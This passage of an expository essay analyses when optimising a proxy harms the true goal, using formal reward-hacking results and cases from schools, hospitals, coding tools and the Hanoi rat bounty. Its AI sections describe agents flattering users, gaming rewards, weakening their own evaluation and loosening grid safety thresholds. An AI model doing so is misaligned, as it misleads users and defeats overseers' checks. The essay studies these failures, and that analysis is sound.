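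The main step resembles the earlier proof. If the set of states worth at least u is compact, one of them has the highest proxy value in the set. From that state, the system can still lower an ignored attribute and use what this frees up to raise the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state in the set, so a system that keeps approaching the proxy's maximum must eventually leave the set for good.

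The proviso about how far an attribute can fall is easy to overlook, and the content example shows its importance. An attribute below zero would use up resources there, because its square is positive, so the system has no reason to go below zero and the total stops falling at 14.1. (Strictly speaking, this also breaks the model's assumption that cost rises with each attribute.)

### Worse than the best, or worse than before

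Neth finds compactness both too weak and too strong as an explanation of proxy failure. His example has two attributes, x and y, which might stand for happiness and beauty. Neither can be negative, and

V = x + y, P = x, 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best state is x = y = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32, where V is 6.64. The proxy is highest at y = 0 and x = log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25, where V is also 4.25. Starting from (3, 3), a system that first uses the spare resources and then sacrifices y might go through these states:

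| State (x, y) | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 6 |
| (3.58, 3) | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| (4, 2) | 4 | 6 |
| (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The target, y, rises a little and then falls, dropping two points as the proxy gains its last quarter of a point. Stopping at the second row would have given a good result.

Starting from (2, 2), however, the same optimisation ends with a gain, because V was only 4 to begin with. The compactness condition is too weak in the sense that it holds in both cases and so doesn't tell them apart. Only the lower limit on y prevents a worse result. If y could fall another ten points, to −10, x would rise by only 0.07, to 4.32, and V would be −5.68.

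The condition is too strong because it excludes every target that has a lower bound. For example, replacing V by 1/(1 + e^(−V)) keeps the ranking of all the states but confines the values to between 0 and 1. Every feasible state is then worth at least 0, and without the lower limits on x and y the feasible states extend without limit, so the set of feasible states worth at least 0 isn't compact. Yet optimising x from (3, 3) still makes things worse. The theorem therefore can't be a general account of when proxies fail. This isn't a flaw in the theorem, which concerns unlimited losses and could hardly apply to a target with a lower bound.

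Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state that maximises the target, at least one attribute the proxy ignores is above its lowest value. Optimising the proxy drives all the ignored attributes to their lowest values, so under this condition it can't maximise the target. *Actual Balance* holds if some ignored attribute is above its lowest value at the start, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its lowest is worse than the start. Fully optimising the proxy then leaves things worse than doing nothing.

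In the example, Minimal Balance holds because the best state has y = 3.32. The highest achievable V with y = 0 is 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where V is 6, and fails at (2, 2), where V is 4.

Neth defines a loss for each comparison. The *ideal proxy loss* is the target's best attainable value minus its value at the proxy's optimum, or 6.64 − 4.25, which gives 2.40 when calculated from the unrounded values. The *actual proxy loss* is the target's value at the start minus its value at the proxy's optimum, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2). The actual loss can never exceed the ideal loss, because no starting point is better than the best state. The ideal loss also sets a limit on how much value is worth giving up to find and optimise the true target, which here is 2.40.

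The two conditions also require less of the target than compactness does. Minimal Balance requires knowing only which states are best, and Actual Balance requires knowing only which states are better than others. Neither requires a numerical measure of how much better one state is than another.

Actual Balance nearly assumes what it is supposed to explain, though, since it includes the claim that exhausting an ignored attribute is worse than the present. The remaining question is whether it is true in a given case. Neth finds it plausible because the present is usually somewhat well-rounded, and there may be reasons for the way things are even if nobody has measured them. This is persuasive for a university department whose papers already have some merit, but less so for a school where pupils learn very little of anything, which looks more like (2, 2).

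The model also covers only the end of the process, when an optimiser controls everything and can convert every ignored attribute into a higher score. Real agents control less and stop sooner, and the remedies Neth considers, such as halting once the target starts to fall, work only if they do.

### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to trained AI systems and draw a stronger conclusion. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among N aspects of quality. Effort eᵢ produces quality gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns. The designer values each aspect at wᵢ, but the evaluation covers only K of the N, giving each of those a reward weight rᵢ. The agent behaves as if its own weight on an aspect were

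λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the score, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort than the designer would like into aspects the score doesn't cover, and that it puts in less whenever every aspect gets some effort. They also prove that the total value is below the best possible.

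Suppose a designer values two aspects equally at 1, but the evaluation covers only one of them, with reward weight 1. If the quality of each aspect is the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of its own weights, which are 1 for the evaluated aspect and 1 − λ for the other. When λ = ½, the weights are 1 and ½, so effort splits 80/20. With an effort budget of 1, the value to the designer is √0.8 + √0.2 = 1.34, which is 5 per cent less than the 2√0.5 = 1.41 from an even split. When λ = 0.9, the weights are 1 and 0.1, so effort splits 99/1 and the value is 23 per cent less than from an even split.

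Wang and Huang define the distortion index for an aspect as the agent's weight on it divided by the designer's. At λ = ½, the index is 1 for the covered aspect and ½ for the other. They suggest calculating it before deployment, since developers can examine how a reward model responds to each aspect of an answer, which employers can rarely do with a human appraisal. For example, if the raters behind a reward model struggle to tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing error, the index will be higher for pleasing the user than for accuracy, and we should expect the agent to flatter.

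The index is useful for comparing aspects, because an aspect gains or loses effort according to how its index compares with the others. Wang and Huang also treat 1 as a threshold and wrongly claim that a covered aspect with an index below 1 gets too little effort. In the example with λ = ½, lowering the reward weight to 0.9 gives the covered aspect an index of 0.95, yet it gets 78 per cent of the effort, well above the ideal half.

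The inevitable loss is relative to an ideal agent that has the same budget and wants exactly what the designer wants. Neth calls this the ideal loss, and it is always positive. We can't infer anything about the actual loss, because the model has no starting point to measure it from. A score may also make an agent work harder. In the example with λ = ½, an 11 per cent increase in total effort makes up for the uneven split, and with λ = 0.9 it takes 67 per cent. If effort increases by more than that, the designer is better off with the score than with an agent who divides the original effort perfectly.

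Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as AI systems get more tools. Each tool adds at least one aspect of quality, and so does a fixed fraction of the pairs of tools, since one tool's output may be the wrong input for another. The number of aspects therefore grows with the square of the number of tools. They assume that covering each aspect costs at least a certain amount and that spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that square, so the share of aspects covered tends to zero. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one aspect, and developers can check five aspects per tool, they cover 50 of 55 aspects with 10 tools but only 500 of 5,050 with 100.

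The conclusion about coverage follows from these assumptions, but Wang and Huang's other conclusion, that the distortion keeps getting worse, does not. If the square-root example is extended to many equally valued aspects, with λ still ½, the loss is 5 per cent when the evaluation covers half of them, about 3.5 per cent when it covers a tenth and 0.5 per cent when it covers a hundredth. The loss becomes small because nearly all the aspects are then uncovered, so effort is spread almost evenly across them. The loss would grow if the reward on the covered aspects rose as their number shrank, but that is a further assumption.

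Wang and Huang's objection to judging the whole result with one score is also doubtful. They say that a single number covers a single aspect and so loses the most information, but an agent that maximised a number equal to the designer's total value would divide its effort perfectly. Such a score is hard to obtain, for reasons that have little to do with how many numbers the evaluator reports. Wang and Huang also conjecture, without a complete proof, that above some level of capability an agent would begin spending effort on weakening the evaluation itself.

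### School tests with and without consequences

If pupils have learned more mathematics, they should do better on any reasonable test of it. Researchers can therefore check gains on a high-stakes test, one with consequences for schools or pupils, against results on a low-stakes test of the same subject that nobody has a reason to prepare for. A gain that appears only on the high-stakes test is called score inflation.

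In the early 1990s, Kentucky began to reward and penalise schools by their results on a new state test. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) compared these results with those of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of pupils across the United States and has no consequences for their schools. Between 1992 and 1996, fourth-grade mathematics scores rose by about 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread) on the state test and by less than 0.2 on the national one. In fourth-grade reading, the state scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while the national scores did not rise.

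Part of such a gap may have innocent causes. The two tests don't cover exactly the same material, and pupils may not try as hard when nothing depends on the result. Some of the mathematics gains also appeared on the national test, so pupils may well have learned something, though far less than the state results suggested.

Chicago gives a closer view of where the effort went. In the mid-1990s the city began to hold back pupils with low scores and to put schools with poor results on probation. Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, found that mathematics and reading scores rose sharply compared with earlier trends and with other large cities in the Midwest. Among younger pupils, however, scores on a state exam with low stakes did not improve. His analysis of individual questions suggested that the gains came from skills specific to the test and from pupils trying harder.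 Teachers also shifted away from science and social studies, which carried low stakes, and schools placed more pupils in special education. (Some Chicago teachers altered answer sheets too, but that requires no change in teaching at all.)

An experiment in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had a different result. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports on schools chosen by lottery, where teachers could earn bonuses based on their pupils' gains in mathematics and language. After two years, pupils in these schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in comparison schools. They also did better on questions designed to test understanding, and in science and social studies, for which teachers earned no bonus.

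The multitask model allows for both outcomes. A pupil who reads better can learn more science from a textbook, so the paid and unpaid subjects in Andhra Pradesh may have helped each other, which corresponds to a negative C₁₂. The teachers may also have had more effort to spare. In Chicago, some of the time for reading seems to have come from science.

### Hospital waiting times in England

In the early 2000s the British government set waiting-time targets for English hospitals, published ratings of each hospital's performance, and made clear that managers could lose their jobs over poor results. Waiting times fell. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments dropped from about 23 per cent in 2002 to about 5 per cent in 2004.

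The same paper describes how Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Holmstrom and Milgrom feared this kind of shift in effort from unmeasured tasks to measured ones.

Results across England as a whole were better. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper and colleagues, 2010) compared England with Scotland, which did not put the same pressure on its managers. Waiting times fell in England relative to Scotland, and the study found no sign that hospitals had diverted activity from less closely monitored care or that patients left hospital in worse health. This is compatible with what happened in Bristol, because an average over many hospitals can hide a disaster in one of them.

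In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), Gruber, Hoe and Stoye studied the four-hour target for emergency departments. An unusual number of patients left just before the four hours were up. By estimating how long these patients would have stayed without the target, the researchers calculated that it shortened their waits by about 20 minutes. The target also led doctors to order more treatment and admit more patients to expensive hospital beds. Yet deaths among the affected patients fell by about 14 per cent, and the evidence suggested that the shorter waits were responsible.

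Some of those admissions probably wasted money, so a planner with perfect information could presumably have done better. But most patients seem to have been better off than before the target. In Neth's terms, this suggests a positive ideal loss and a negative actual loss. The waits had been so long that shortening them was valuable in itself, even when it was done crudely.

### More code, but not as much more software

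AI tools have greatly reduced the work of writing code, but testing it, reviewing it and deciding what to release still take people's time. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that the tools raised programmers' activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

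*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He et al., 2026) compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that hadn't. The amount of new code jumped in the first month, but the increase had faded after about two months. Warnings from automatic code checks rose by about 30 per cent and code complexity by about 40 per cent, and both increases lasted.

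Neither study shows that anyone wrote extra code to look productive. Programmers who wanted only to finish useful software might produce the same figures if review and testing held them up. Releases and downloads are also proxies, and a program that helps a company's own staff may never appear in either. But a given amount of activity now indicates less finished software than it did before these tools arrived. A manager who still relied on the old relation between activity and output would overestimate output, even if every programmer were honest. If she also began to pay bonuses for activity, programmers could earn them with far less effort than before.

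## When a proxy can be optimised safely

If a farmer weighs the wheat from only two of his three fields, leaving out the third does harm only if he can raise the weighed total by neglecting that field. For linear measures, a short calculation shows when this is possible.

Write the proxy and the target as weighted sums, P = p·s and V = v·s, where s lists the attributes and p and v list their weights. The target's weights split into a multiple of the proxy's weights and a remainder at right angles to them:

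v = cp + w, with p·w = 0.

Unless V is proportional to P, w isn't zero. A change of −w then leaves P where it was but lowers V by |w|². Now add a small step εp, which raises P by ε|p|². The two changes together alter V by

εc|p|² − |w|²,

which is negative if ε is small enough. So P has risen and V has fallen.

For the farmer, p = (1, 1, 0) and v = (1, 1, 1), so c = 1 and w = (0, 0, 1). With ε = 0.1, he loses 1 tonne of wheat in the third field and gains 0.1 tonnes in each of the other two. The weighed total rises by 0.2 tonnes while the harvest falls by 0.8 tonnes.

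No such change exists if V is a positive multiple of P. The calculation also assumes that the farmer can make the change. If a neighbour works the third field and nothing the farmer does affects it, the farmer can't sacrifice it to improve his own two, and weighing the harvest from those two is a good guide to what he controls.

### Hackable pairs

An AI agent chooses a policy instead of adjusting fields, but much the same calculation applies. Each policy determines how often, on average, the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counted less. The policy's expected return is found by multiplying each of these counts by the matching reward and adding the results, so it is linear in the counts.

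Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a target hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J_P(π′) > J_P(π) and J_V(π′) < J_V(π),

where J_P and J_V are the expected returns under the proxy and the target. They proved that if the set contains an open set and neither reward is trivial, the pair is hackable unless the proxy and the target rank all the policies in exactly the same order.

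A reward is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same value. No policy beats another on a trivial proxy, so nobody can hack it and there is no point in optimising it. An open set contains some policy and all the policies close enough to it. For example, a robot that can turn left 30 per cent of the time in some situation can also do so 29.9 or 30.1 per cent of the time, and it can make such adjustments separately in every situation. A fixed list of policies contains no open set.

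*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that the bad pairs also occur among policies that sensible training might produce. The theorem still holds for the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best one, and for the set that choose one action at least 99 per cent of the time in every state. The proof compares the directions in which a small change of policy raises each return fastest. If the two directions differ anywhere in the open set, some small change raises one return and lowers the other, and if they agree wherever both exist, the two rewards must rank all policies alike.

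More proxies are unhackable when the choice is among finitely many policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that every target then has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found that their proof only works if the policies' visit counts don't all lie on a single line.

Suppose a robot cleans one room each night and has three policies: always the kitchen, always the hall, or a coin toss between them. The coin toss's expected visit counts are halfway between those of the other two policies, so its value is too, whatever the rewards. If the kitchen has the higher true value, a proxy can only rank the three policies in the same order, reverse the order or tie them all. Now suppose the third policy is to always clean the bathroom instead, and the true values are 3 for the kitchen, 2 for the hall and 1 for the bathroom. A proxy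 that gives them 1, 1 and 0 never ranks a worse policy above a better one, so it is unhackable. But it doesn't distinguish the kitchen from the hall, so a robot that maximises it may choose the hall. Designing this proxy also requires knowing that the bathroom has the lowest true value.

### Hackable does not mean hacked

The theorem shows only that a bad pair of policies exists. Training may never move from the better policy to the worse one, and the difference between them may be too small to matter. For example, a proxy that weights one of two equally important attributes at 1.001 instead of 1 is hackable, but few people would worry about it.

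A world model, which is an agent's learned prediction of how its surroundings will respond to its actions, is also a proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, under the same conditions as for rewards, every imperfect world model reverses the order of some pair of policies, so that the worse policy looks better in the model. The paper then works out how far ahead an agent can plan before a reversal can become large.

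Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the most by which the model can misjudge the probability of any set of next states. If the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)],

then no two policies exist that the model and reality rank in opposite orders, each by more than ε. With ε = 1 and a model error of 1 per cent, H is 11 steps. With an error of 0.01 per cent it is 101 steps, so planning about ten times as far takes a model a hundred times as accurate.

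### Policies as points in a polytope

Optimising a proxy often helps at first and does harm later. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this with geometry. Each policy's visit counts are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. Its corners are deterministic policies. Since returns are linear in the visit counts, optimising a reward means going as far as possible in one direction without leaving the polytope.

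A two-dimensional example shows what happens at the walls. Let the available points satisfy

x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ 2 and 2x + y ≤ 6,

with V = x + y and P = x. The optimiser starts at (0, 2) and always moves in whichever available direction raises P fastest.

| Point (x, y) | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 3 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 4 |
| (2.5, 1) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |

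The optimiser can raise x without changing y until it reaches the sloping wall at (2, 2). From then on, each extra unit of x lowers y by two units. The proxy keeps rising, though more slowly per unit of distance, while the target falls. The final point is still better than the start, so in Neth's terms the actual loss is −1, while the ideal loss is 1.

The angle between the proxy's direction and the target's is 45° here. If the proxy had been x + 0.6y, sliding down the slope would have lowered it, so the optimiser would have stopped at the best point. Among proxies that give y too little weight, the optimiser slides only if the angle exceeds about 18°. A small angle therefore makes a fall less likely, but how small it must be depends on the shape of the polytope.

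Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy first raises and then lowers the true return. They used small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states, and blended pairs of randomly drawn rewards to get proxies at various angles to the target. The rise and fall occurred in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. Carefully designed proxies may do better or worse than these random ones.

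### Stopping before the fall

Suppose a designer knows only that the target's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. A step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction raises the proxy by |p| cos φ per unit of distance. In the worst case the target's direction lies a further θ away on the other side, at an angle of φ + θ to the step. The step then lowers the target if φ + θ is more than 90°, which happens exactly when cos φ < sin θ. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop the optimiser as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below

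|p| sin θ.

In the example, |p| is 1, so a bound of 45° gives a threshold of 0.71. The gain per unit of distance is 1 on the way to (2, 2) and 1/√5, or about 0.45, down the slope after it. The rule therefore stops the optimiser at (2, 2), the best point. With a mistaken bound of 20°, the threshold would be 0.34 and the optimiser would continue to (3, 0).

The rule is pessimistic because it guards against every target within the angle. If the target were 3x + y, only 18° from the proxy, descending the slope from (2, 2) to (3, 0) would raise V from 8 to 9. A designer who knew only that the target was within 45° of the proxy would still stop at (2, 2). In the simulations the rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small.

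The rule also had an advantage in the simulations, because Karwowski and colleagues had generated the true rewards and could calculate the angle. Outside a simulation, someone has to estimate it, perhaps by paying experts to judge a sample of the agent's behaviour. If the assumed bound on the angle is too small, the result can be as bad as with no rule. The rule also requires visit counts, which are hard to estimate in a large environment.

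### How much a designer would have to specify

A designer who can't bound the angle might try to put more of what she wants into the proxy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information this would take for an extremely capable agent. Their agent knows its environment fully and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The rewards are consequentialist, meaning they depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about.

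The mutual information I(V; P) is the number of bits by which knowing the proxy P reduces uncertainty about the target V. If the designer conveys her wishes in a message of k bits, and the agent builds its proxy from the message alone, then k ≥ I(V; P). This follows from the data-processing inequality, since the agent can't extract more information about the target than the message contains. The message can take any form, such as a formula or a set of human comparisons.

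Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the best average result from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the target. A humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the average result of expertly optimising a reward chosen without any such knowledge. A superintelligent robot that maximised some random function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce the right images, which would be far worse. They call a result catastrophic if its average value is below a threshold between the two baselines. The threshold can be as high as the first baseline, so results only slightly worse than the fallen robot can also count as catastrophic.

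On a scale where values run from −1 to 1, let c be the threshold and b the second baseline plus half the standard deviation of the results behind it. Let a be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the probability that an agent trying to bring it about would succeed, averaged over the environments it might face. The main theorem is that avoiding catastrophe requires

I(V; P) ≥ (1/a) × D(c ‖ b),

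where D(c ‖ b) = c log₂(c/b) + (1 − c) log₂((1 − c)/(1 − b)) is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability c and one with probability b.

The factor 1/a comes from not knowing what will be possible. Suppose outcomes are divided at random into L groups, and only one group will be attainable, but the designer doesn't know which. The agent will choose the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest. A randomly chosen outcome is good with probability b, and raising this probability to c for the top-ranked outcome in one group takes at least D(c ‖ b) bits. Because the proxy must work for all L groups, and information about one group reveals nothing about the others, the minimum total is L × D(c ‖ b), with L = 1/a.

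If c = 0.5, b = 0.01 and a is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph. Marklund and colleagues get much larger figures by considering a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. A full record of one outcome might take terabytes, and a contingency plan would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes, which is impossible. But for D(c ‖ b) alone to reach a terabyte with c = 0.5, b would have to be about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. The impossible figures therefore depend on good outcomes being extraordinarily rare among all conceivable records.

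### The assumptions behind the bound

The result depends most on the assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent and equally uncertain in advance. Under this assumption, an agent that learns that a blackout at noon is bad learns nothing about a blackout a minute later. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes come in known groups. Values are the same within a group and independent between groups, and *a* becomes the attainability of the most attainable group.

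They argue that *a* would stay tiny because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. This is plausible for narrow groups, but suppose one group consists of every outcome in which the agent does nothing and the grid runs as before. The agent can always reach that group, so *a* is 1 and the bound in the numerical example drops from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. If everyone knows that this outcome is tolerable, its value is also already less uncertain than the others', which breaks the assumption in another way.

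The theorem also assumes that the target is independent of what is attainable, and that the proxy carries no information about the environment beyond what follows from the target. A designer who knows which outcomes are likely to be possible doesn't have to plan for the rest. Finally, the theorem assumes that the designer fixes the proxy in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want, by asking questions or from their reactions, but they prove nothing about how well this would work.

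The grid example doesn't depend on the theorem. The proxy counts outages, most of which are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A capable agent could reduce outages by loosening the thresholds, but this would risk a serious blackout. A designer who thinks of this can forbid it. The paper's concern is that there are too many such possibilities to list, which may well be true even if the bound greatly overstates what it would take to describe them.

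### Limited agents

In this model, a weak agent can be both safe and useful even with a poor proxy. Marklund and colleagues start with the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment, and let the agent choose among them at random. The agent picks the probabilities that maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − D(new probabilities ‖ equal probabilities),

where λ is the optimisation pressure. If λ is small, the agent only slightly favours the policies that score well. Provided some of these policies sometimes turn out better than others, then for any budget of bits, however small, there is a proxy within the budget and a λ above zero that beat the first baseline on average. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law.

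The law establishes that a suitable λ exists but not how to find it, and the improvement may be tiny. Limiting the KL divergence also doesn't make every proxy safe to optimise, as the results on heavy-tailed errors showed. Still, the law fits the polytope example, where a little optimisation of a crude proxy doubled the target.

### Watching the target and changing the proxy

A designer who could see V in the polytope would not need the angle, because she could halt the optimiser when V began to fall. In practice, halting works best when the target is difficult but not impossible to observe, so that she can check it occasionally. She must also be able to stop the process in time and tolerate any loss since the last check.

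Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that designers change the proxy as the optimisation proceeds. In their content recommender, optimising only revenue and engagement eventually lowered V from 18 to 14.1. Suppose instead that the system moves gradually and the designers switch the proxy to diversity and well-being once revenue and engagement reach 6. Diversity and well-being are then each at about 3.7, and V is 19.5, just past its peak of 20. After the switch, V climbs back to 20, then falls to 19.5 as diversity and well-being keep rising. The designers switch again at that point, which keeps V well above 14.1.

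To do this, the designers must know that diversity and well-being matter, and must notice when either is running low. If they knew the whole formula for V, they could have used it from the start. Changing the proxy therefore helps most when people can recognise a shortage that they couldn't have put into a formula beforehand. An attribute that nobody thinks to check will be left out of every proxy in the sequence. Each update also faces Neth's dilemma, because a description of value detailed enough to guide the update may be too detailed to use.

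### Training against every correlated target

A correlation is often easier to estimate than an angle between rewards, because one can calculate it from ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) starts with a reference policy whose behaviour people already find acceptable, and assumes that the proxy and the target have a correlation of r > 0 across the situations and actions that occur under that policy. It defines reward hacking as the case where optimising such a proxy leads to a lower true return than the reference policy's. This standard is stricter than hackability because it compares the trained policy with a particular starting point.

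Their method penalises the new policy for spending its time differently from the reference policy. If μ(i) is the share of time that the new policy spends on situation and action i, and μ₀(i) is the reference policy's share, the penalty is proportional to the square root of

χ² = Σ μ(i)²/μ₀(i) − 1.

The penalty is larger when r is smaller, and it grows quickly if the new policy often does things the reference policy rarely does.

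Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train instead against the worst target that has a correlation of r with the proxy. Rescale both rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Any such target can then be written as

V = rP + √(1 − r²) Z,

where Z also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and is uncorrelated with P. Let m be the average proxy reward under the new policy. The first term contributes rm. The second depends on the part of the change in behaviour that the proxy doesn't account for, whose size is √(χ² − m²), and in the worst case Z points directly against it. The guaranteed gain over the reference policy is therefore

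rm − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − m²).

Suppose a video site shows four kinds of video equally often, and the rescaled proxy based on clicks is 1 for kinds A and B and −1 for C and D. The site could raise the average proxy to 1 by showing only A or by showing A and B equally often.

| New policy | m | χ² | Guaranteed gain if r = 0.5 | Guaranteed gain if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B equally | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
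| Only A | 1 | 3 | −0.72 | 0.28 |

Both policies get the same score, but viewers may dislike A and love B. With r = 0.5, the true values could be −0.72 for A, 1.72 for B and −0.5 for each of the others. These values average to 0 and have the right correlation with clicks. Showing both A and B protects the site against this. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty would still charge the mixed policy for its full χ², even though that policy's worst-case gain is positive for every positive r.

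The guarantee covers only what the reference policy does at least occasionally. If the site has never shown a fifth kind of video, the correlation puts no limit on how bad that kind might be. Liu and colleagues estimate the ratio μ/μ₀ with a neural network. They found that Laidlaw and colleagues' original procedure trained this network too little, so the resulting policies still did things the reference policy never did. Training the network more thoroughly made the older method more robust too.

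They tested their method in five simulated settings, including traffic control, pandemic policy and a language model trained with a small reward model as proxy and a much larger one as target. Their policies had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and remained competitive on the true reward. The better worst-case returns were to be expected, since they trained for the worst case, so the result on the true reward is more informative. In the traffic and pandemic settings they also drew 1,000 possible targets at each of several levels of correlation. Their basic method had the highest average return and the lowest variance at a wide range of these levels, but the differences in average return shrank as the correlation weakened.

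Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose the correlation r. They tried several values in each setting and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return, which gave 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose monitoring and 0.4 for the other two. A value chosen this way is a parameter of the method and is not evidence that the real correlation is that high.

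A second version of the method assumes that the target is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. This excludes many far-fetched targets and shows which features a policy is most vulnerable to. In the pandemic setting, for example, the proxy covers infections and the severity of restrictions but omits political costs, which count heavily in the true reward. Liu and colleagues also tested both versions against targets that included features missing from training. Worst-case performance declined for the second version but hardly changed for the version without the assumption.

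## Changing the measure without changing the outcome

A farmer who neglects his third field still has to grow the wheat he weighs from the other two. But when the French colonial government in Hanoi offered a reward for killing rats in 1902, people found ways to collect it without killing the rats.

The city's new sewers were full of rats, and officials feared that the rats' fleas would spread bubonic plague. They offered about a cent for each rat. In *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018), the historian says officials accepted tails as proof because they didn't want people bringing in thousands of dead rats. After about three months, officials discovered live rats without tails outside the city. They also found villagers who farmed rats for their tails and traders who brought rats in from all over northern Vietnam.

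The target was fewer rats in the city, and the proxy was the number of tails. Requiring whole bodies would have helped less than one might expect.

| What someone does | Reward if tails count | Reward if only bodies count | Wild rats in Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills a rat in the sewers | Yes | Yes | One fewer |
| Cuts off a sewer rat's tail and releases the rat | Yes | No | Unchanged |
| Breeds a rat and kills it | Yes | Yes | Unchanged |
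| Brings in a dead rat from the country | Yes | Yes | Unchanged |

### What the records show about rats and cobras

Vann's research began with about a hundred identical forms in a French archive, which list the rats killed each day in two districts of Hanoi from April to July 1902. The totals start at a few hundred a day, climb past 20,000 and fall back to zero. Nothing in the file explains the totals, and Vann worked out the story behind them over many years from other archives, memoirs and medical records.

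The fraud seems well established, but its size is unknown. Vann said in Franceschini's interview *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* that even the daily count of dead rats was "really a best guess". Accounts differ on when the public bounty began. In that interview, it starts in April. According to Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, the city first hired squads of rat-catchers, who killed 20,114 rats on 12 June, and only later opened the bounty to everyone. If that is right, the highest totals came from real hunting in the sewers and can't be used to estimate the fraud. Vann told Saigoneer that the French were furious because the bounty was increasing the number of rats, but nobody seems to have counted the living ones.

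There is much weaker evidence for the more famous story that people in British India bred cobras for a reward and released them when the payments stopped. Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces the rumour through newspapers and government files. In 1872 the Madras government began paying for dead venomous snakes. People brought in 74 that March and 425,057 the next March. The government then halved the payment and restricted it to cobras. A newspaper reported an allegation that people were breeding cobras, but added that wild ones were plentiful.

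In 1877 the government of Bombay argued against higher rewards because people would start breeding snakes, though it cited no case of anyone doing so. Ten years later it asked the Bombay Natural History Society about this, and the society's secretary called the idea "highly improbable". He thought the rumour came from people who found snake eggs and kept them until they hatched, to see whether the young were venomous. The Friends of Snakes Society, which campaigns to protect snakes and wants economists to drop the story, found no record of a cobra farm or a prosecution. Missing records can't prove that nobody bred cobras, but there is far better evidence for the rat farms.

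### From lost information to a counterfeit score

A proxy is separable if some available action can raise it without raising the target. This depends on what would happen if somebody acted, so a correlation in past data can't settle it. Before the bounty, a severed tail was presumably good evidence of a dead rat, because nobody had a reason to cut one off a living rat. (Releasing a rat without its tail isn't enough to make a hackable pair, because it leaves the number of rats as it was.)

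Several things have to be true before someone produces a score without the target:

1. The proxy loses information.
2. Some situations with the same score therefore differ in value.
3. Somebody can bring about one of the low-value situations.
4. This costs that person less than earning the same score through the target.
5. The person wants the score enough to do it.

A proxy may leave out only differences that don't matter, like the split between the farmer's first two fields. Even when cases with equal scores differ in value, people may not be able to exploit the difference.

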